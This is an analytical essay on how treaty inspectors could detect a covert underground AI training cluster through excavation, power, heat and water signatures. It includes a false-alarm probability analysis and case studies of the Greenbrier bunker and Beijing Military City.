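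An inspector can also listen to the digging. Happer and colleagues calculated that three or more sensors can locate a source by comparing their recordings, to within about 20 to 50 metres in solid rock at the highest useful frequencies. That is enough to tell a declared tunnel from halls a few hundred metres to one side. But at those frequencies each sensor must be within 200 to 600 metres of the source in rock, or 20 to 60 metres in soil. A single line of sensors along a 20-kilometre tunnel would need between 17 and 50 of them, and a good array needs width as well. Under a high mountain the sensors would have to be inside the tunnel, so the host would have to allow them.

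### Work that continues after opening

When a road or metro line opens, most of the builders leave. A state that had dug halls beside it would still have to install the cluster, unless it had done so under cover of the main works. Andersson estimates that a 100 MW AI data centre takes 4,000 to 5,000 person-years of work, which scales to 6,000 to 7,500 for the reference cluster. Some of that work happens in factories elsewhere, but even a quarter of it on site would keep 1,100 to 1,400 people busy for 16 months.

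An open road tunnel has no obvious need for a large workforce. Maintenance explains small crews, night closures and fresh asphalt, but it doesn't easily explain large transformers, pipes a metre wide or truckloads of electronics. The inspector should ask for the contract that covers the work and check whether its value and the equipment it lists fit the declared repair.

The test is much weaker at a mine, where digging normally continues for decades, and at a hydropower station, where the generators may start up one by one over a year or more. It also fails if the host delays the opening. A delay alone proves little, as Snowy 2.0 shows, but it warrants a visit if crews have stopped removing rock and are still receiving heavy electrical equipment.

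### Power demand at the quietest hour

The most useful electricity reading is the lowest of the year. At that hour, trains have stopped, a mine's mill may be closed for maintenance, and a shelter is empty. The remaining load should come from pumps, fans and lights, and an engineer can calculate how much power they need.

Drainage is often the largest of these loads. Pumps that are 75 per cent efficient need about 6.5 MW to lift one cubic metre of water a second from a depth of 500 metres. A mine would have to pump out 23 cubic metres a second, the flow of a small river, to account for the reference cluster's 150 MW. The inspector could measure that flow where the mine discharges it.

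Smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw a flat load like a cluster's, and Koopmanschap and Barten add telephone exchanges and buildings with a lot of refrigeration. They also cite an estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Honest operators therefore already produce the same pattern in many places, though few of them are at the end of a tunnel.

Power readings taken every second may distinguish AI training from a smelter. Thousands of chips work in step, so when they pause to exchange or save data, their power use drops and recovers together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. A battery or a dummy load that deliberately wastes power can smooth these swings, so a site without them could still be training AI. Power use at a cluster that answers users' questions would follow their waking hours more closely than at one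 that trains a model.

An inspector must first find the cluster's power supply. Happer and colleagues heard about airborne magnetic sensors that could detect power lines up to 40 kilometres away and as deep as 100 metres underground. An aircraft carrying these sensors could therefore trace even a buried cable back to its substation, but it would need permission to enter the country's airspace.

A cluster with its own power station would avoid the grid, but it would need fuel. To supply 150 MW, diesel engines that are 40 per cent efficient would burn about 900 cubic metres a day, enough to fill 30 tanker trucks. A gas plant would need a pipeline. A nuclear reactor would need very few deliveries, so it would be the hardest source to trace by its fuel supply.

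### Heat that no process explains

On-site generation would keep the cluster from showing up in grid demand, but it would make the heat harder to hide because the generators add their own. With diesel engines, the site would have to remove about 375 MW of heat instead of 150 MW. With a reactor that is 33 per cent efficient, it would have to remove 450 MW.

In a year, the reference cluster would release enough heat to warm a cube of granite 600 metres on a side by 10°C, but heat spreads only a few metres through rock in that time. The rock near the halls would quickly become hot, so the operators would have to send nearly all the heat outside.

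If the cluster used evaporative cooling towers, they would consume about 5,300 cubic metres of water a day, as much as a town of 35,000 people using 150 litres each. An inspector can look for the supply pipe, the pumping station or the permit to draw water. Mills and smelters also use cooling water, so at a mine the inspector needs to check whether the amount fits the tonnage processed. At a road tunnel or public shelter, almost any large water supply would be suspicious.

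According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling towers serve 43 per cent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres but only 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a tower beside a small building is much stronger evidence than one beside a large building. Tall ground-mounted towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A row of them outside a portal, with no factory nearby, would be one of the clearest signs of a hidden cluster that an analyst could find in a satellite image.

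A site that discharges its heat into a river or the sea would not have cooling towers, but its pumps, vents and transformers would still vibrate. Happer and colleagues describe a test in which a laser picked up the vibrations of an exhaust stack above underground generators. The same instrument could show that machinery is running at a supposedly idle site, but not what the machinery is for.

### A project that never delivers

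The easiest test is whether a project delivers its ore, water, electricity or passengers when due. Outsiders can often check this from trade statistics, grid data or a train timetable, without visiting the site.

But missing output doesn't prove that a project is a cover story, because honest projects also fail. One example is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that was among the places where Happer and colleagues saw detection methods tested. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after contractors had bored about 23 kilometres of a tunnel 5 metres wide, and it never produced a result. The excavated volume was about 450,000 cubic metres, nearly that of the reference cluster.

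The Texas tunnel would have passed the other tests, because an abandoned excavation uses little power and sheds little heat. Missing output is therefore most informative when the site remains busy. The test is also slow, since a mine or dam can take ten years to start producing, and a cluster could finish several training runs in that time. It does not work for a dual-use site whose civilian half is real.

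### What each stage of the project reveals

Sensors can locate a boring machine, and observers can count trucks, only while crews are digging. In soft soil, the ground settles mostly in the months after digging. Spoil heaps last longer, but crews can spread them or build on them, as at Pickaxe Mountain. An inspector who arrives after construction depends on old satellite images, contractors' records and a walk through the tunnels.

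The fit-out lasts perhaps 9 to 16 months, and it is the only period when supplier evidence and deliveries at the portal point to the same place. The equipment is also easiest to see then, because workers have not yet closed the walls and floors over the pipes and cable trays.

A cluster draws constant power and gives off heat only while it runs. Inspectors can find a large substation or an oversized cooling pipe earlier, but these show only what the site could support. A state could also install a cluster and leave it off. Power and heat measurements would not detect it until it started, but its chips would lose value every month.

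If a treaty takes effect after the digging is done, inspectors can't use spoil or digging noise to detect existing sites and have to rely on power and heat. A duty to declare new sites early would let inspectors use all four signs there.

### How many flagged sites would be false alarms

Suppose a country has 1,000 large underground projects and one of them hides a cluster. A test catches the cluster 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the innocent projects. It would flag about 50 of the 999 innocent ones, so the chance that any given flagged site is the cluster is:

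0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 × 999) = 0.018, or about 2 per cent.

A second test with the same error rates helps greatly if it is *independent*, meaning that an innocent site that fails the first test is no more likely than other innocent sites to fail the second.

| Tests that a site must fail | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance of flagging the cluster | Chance that a flagged site is the cluster |
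|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 90% | 2% |
| Two | 2.5 | 81% | about 25% |
| Three | 0.12 | 73% | 85% |

As the third column shows, requiring more failures makes the cluster more likely to escape. If an inspector accuses only sites that fail all three tests, the accusation is usually right, but the cluster escapes more than a quarter of the time. An inspector who instead flagged any site that failed either of two tests would catch the cluster 99 per cent of the time, but would also flag 97 innocent sites.

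For a treaty, missing the cluster is probably worse than flagging an innocent site, provided that a flag leads to a visit and not straight to an accusation. The American team at Kumchang-ni spent three days on site. Fifty-one such visits would take one team about 150 days, excluding travel, which is demanding but possible within a year. Governments might still object to so many challenge inspections when nearly all the sites are innocent.

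Shortening the list first works better. If only 100 of the 1,000 projects had a power supply and a source of cooling that could support 150 MW, a site flagged by one further test would have a 15 per cent chance of hiding the cluster, and a site flagged by two would have a 77 per cent chance. The further tests could not use power and cooling in the same way again, because the inspector would already have used that information to make the list.

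Real tests are rarely independent. A smelter beside a mine has a large constant load and sheds a lot of heat, so it would fail both the power and heat tests. If the second test wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the innocent sites that had failed the first, instead of 5 per cent, 15 innocent sites would remain and the chance that a flagged site hid a cluster would be only 5 per cent. The heat test is useful alongside the power test mainly because it can catch a cluster that generates its own electricity. Spoil and night-time load are a better pair for ruling out innocent sites, because spoil comes from the digging and the load comes from the machines.

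Insider reports complement physical tests because they do not depend on the same measurements. Baker and colleagues warn, however, that a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The technical methods they propose cannot replace such a programme here, because those methods rely on the chips' own security features or on devices that inspectors attach to known hardware, and neither can find an undeclared site.

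The 90 and 5 per cent rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for underground clusters. They also don't account for the host's choice of site, and a government that knew about the tests would choose a large mine or dam over a road tunnel. If that cut each test's catch rate to 50 per cent, a site flagged by both would have only a 9 per cent chance of being the cluster, and both tests would flag the cluster only a quarter of the time.

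The assumption that a cluster exists matters just as much. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that the country had one, a site that failed two tests would have about a 3 per cent chance of being it, and a third failure would raise that to 37 per cent. An inspector should therefore estimate how likely the state is to cheat before looking at a particular mountain. Missing chips or a defector's account would justify a higher estimate.

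### Covers that lasted: the Greenbrier

Tests built from known cases may catch only clumsy cover stories, because one that worked perfectly would not be in the record. The best reason to take this seriously is the nuclear shelter that the US Congress had built around 1960 under an extension to the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. The shelter stayed secret until 31 May 1992, when Ted Gup described it in the Washington Post.

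The hotel extension was the cover story for the hole, the concrete and the trucks. The hotel was real and full of guests, some of whom attended conventions in an exhibition hall that was part of the shelter. The caretakers posed as television repairmen. With about 10,000 square metres of floor and an average height of 4 metres, the shelter would have had a volume of about 40,000 cubic metres, 8 per cent of the reference cluster's volume.

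Most of the tests would have missed the shelter. The spoil balance might have exposed it if somebody had compared the truckloads with the plans for the new wing, but no foreign inspector had any reason to do so. Work did not continue conspicuously after the opening, and the visible project delivered what it promised. The shelter stood idle for three decades, so it needed little power or cooling.

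A running cluster could not have stayed hidden as the Greenbrier shelter did. A 700-room hotel using a generous 5 kilowatts per room around the clock would draw 3.5 MW, and the reference cluster would need more than 40 times as much. The Greenbrier is therefore strong evidence that tests for digging can fail, but it provides little evidence about tests for power and heat, because the shelter never ran at full load.

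It also shows how publicity can end such secrets. Lewis, who mistakenly places the hotel in Pennsylvania, recounts that public pressure to close the shelter began as soon as the article appeared. He cites a 2013 report of a replacement under Fort McNair, an army post in Washington, and writes that Congress worked hard to keep the replacement out of the press. If the report is right, the second shelter stayed out of the news for perhaps a decade.

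A state hiding a cluster could commit a serious violation with two years of digging, a year of fit-out and a year of training. A cover with a 10 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting those four years, but only a one-in-24 chance of lasting 30. The yearly risk is probably higher for a cluster than for an idle shelter, because more people would have to keep quiet. At Andersson's ratio, a cluster would employ about 250 permanent staff, besides the builders and suppliers. Even so, a treaty inspectorate cannot count on leaks arriving in time.

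### Beijing Military City

Outside experts have given the name Beijing Military City to a building site about 30 kilometres south-west of the Chinese capital. According to SAN's *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*, the Financial Times revealed the site on 30 January 2025, using satellite images and the views of American officials. The officials believed that the site, roughly 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres), would become the largest military command centre in the world.

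Most later accounts repeat the Financial Times report. Taiwan News quotes the report's most cautious source, Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the American agency that studies satellite images. He saw several possible underground facilities, linked by possible passageways, and said a full assessment needed more data. Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* quotes a former American intelligence official who expected the complex to replace the Cold War command centre in the Western Hills.

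Joe Webster argued in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex might partly or even mainly shield a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and editor of the China-Russia Report, presented this as a personal opinion. The post includes an image made with ChatGPT-5, so it dates from August 2025 or later. He pointed to the tight security, the room to expand over a neighbouring golf course, and Qinglong Lake, which could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. He also wrote that there was no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, after what he called a preliminary, non-specialist look.

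His size comparisons are weak because he seems to compare land with floor space. He sets the Chinese site's 1,500 acres of land against about 92 acres for a data centre that Meta plans in Richland Parish, Louisiana. But 92 acres, or 4 million square feet, is the floor space Meta has announced for the buildings, and the land there covers about 2,250 acres. He seems to make the same mistake with the Pentagon, which has about 6.5 million square feet of floor space, or 150 acres, a tenth of the Chinese site's land area.

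The mistake affects the power test. American offices use an average of around 20 watts per square metre, so a complex with the Pentagon's floor space would draw about 12 MW. The reference cluster would stand out beside that. If the Chinese complex really had ten times the floor space, its offices would draw 120 MW and could hide much of the cluster's load in the yearly total. An analyst would then have to look at power use at night and on holidays.

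China does not seem to have stated a purpose for the site, although Webster also writes that its stated purpose justifies the security. China's embassy in Washington told the Financial Times that it was "not aware of the details", and American officials inferred from the images that the site was a command centre. Two of the tests therefore cannot be run, because there is no declared design to compare with the spoil and no promised output to check.

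The digging would not show whether the site held an AI cluster or only a command bunker. The loose rock from the reference cluster would form a layer only 12 centimetres thick if spread evenly over the site, and a command bunker would also need deep halls. Security measures would not distinguish the two either. SAN reports a checkpoint and closed hiking trails, and Global Construction Review describes guards who refused to talk and signs that banned drones and photographs. A command centre would have all of these whether or not it held AI chips. In the false-alarm calculation, a feature that is equally likely under both explanations does not change the odds.

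Heat would be a much better test, and the lake could make the heat easier to detect. A lake's surface sheds very roughly 40 watts per square metre for each degree it is above its natural temperature. At that rate, 150 MW would warm a one-square-kilometre lake by nearly 4°C, and 1 GW would warm it by 25°C. Thermal satellites can detect a difference of 4°C on a lake that size. In winter, when lakes around Beijing freeze, a patch of open water would be visible in ordinary photographs. A larger lake would warm less, and the operators could use cooling towers instead, but the towers would also be visible.

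Other considerations make Webster's idea less likely. No treaty currently limits Chinese AI training, so China has little to evade, and Tencent built its tunnels at Gui'an in full view of state television. One large campus is more efficient than scattered ones, as Webster argues, but if the efficiency lost to distributed training is as tolerable as Scher and Thiergart expect, a state that cared about secrecy would have little reason to choose a site that American intelligence already studies. In favour of the idea, China would almost certainly refuse to open a wartime headquarters to inspectors.

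Al Jazeera (2026) compared commercial satellite images of the site up to 19 May 2026 and estimated its area at about 7.4 square kilometres. It reported that builders were roofing the central blocks and that there were noticeably fewer cranes by 1 April. If construction continues in the usual order, transformers, cooling plant and power lines should follow, and analysts can compare their capacity with what an office complex and a bunker would need. The underground rooms will be harder to measure once the roofs are on, so the images of open pits from 2024 and 2025 may remain the best public record of their size.
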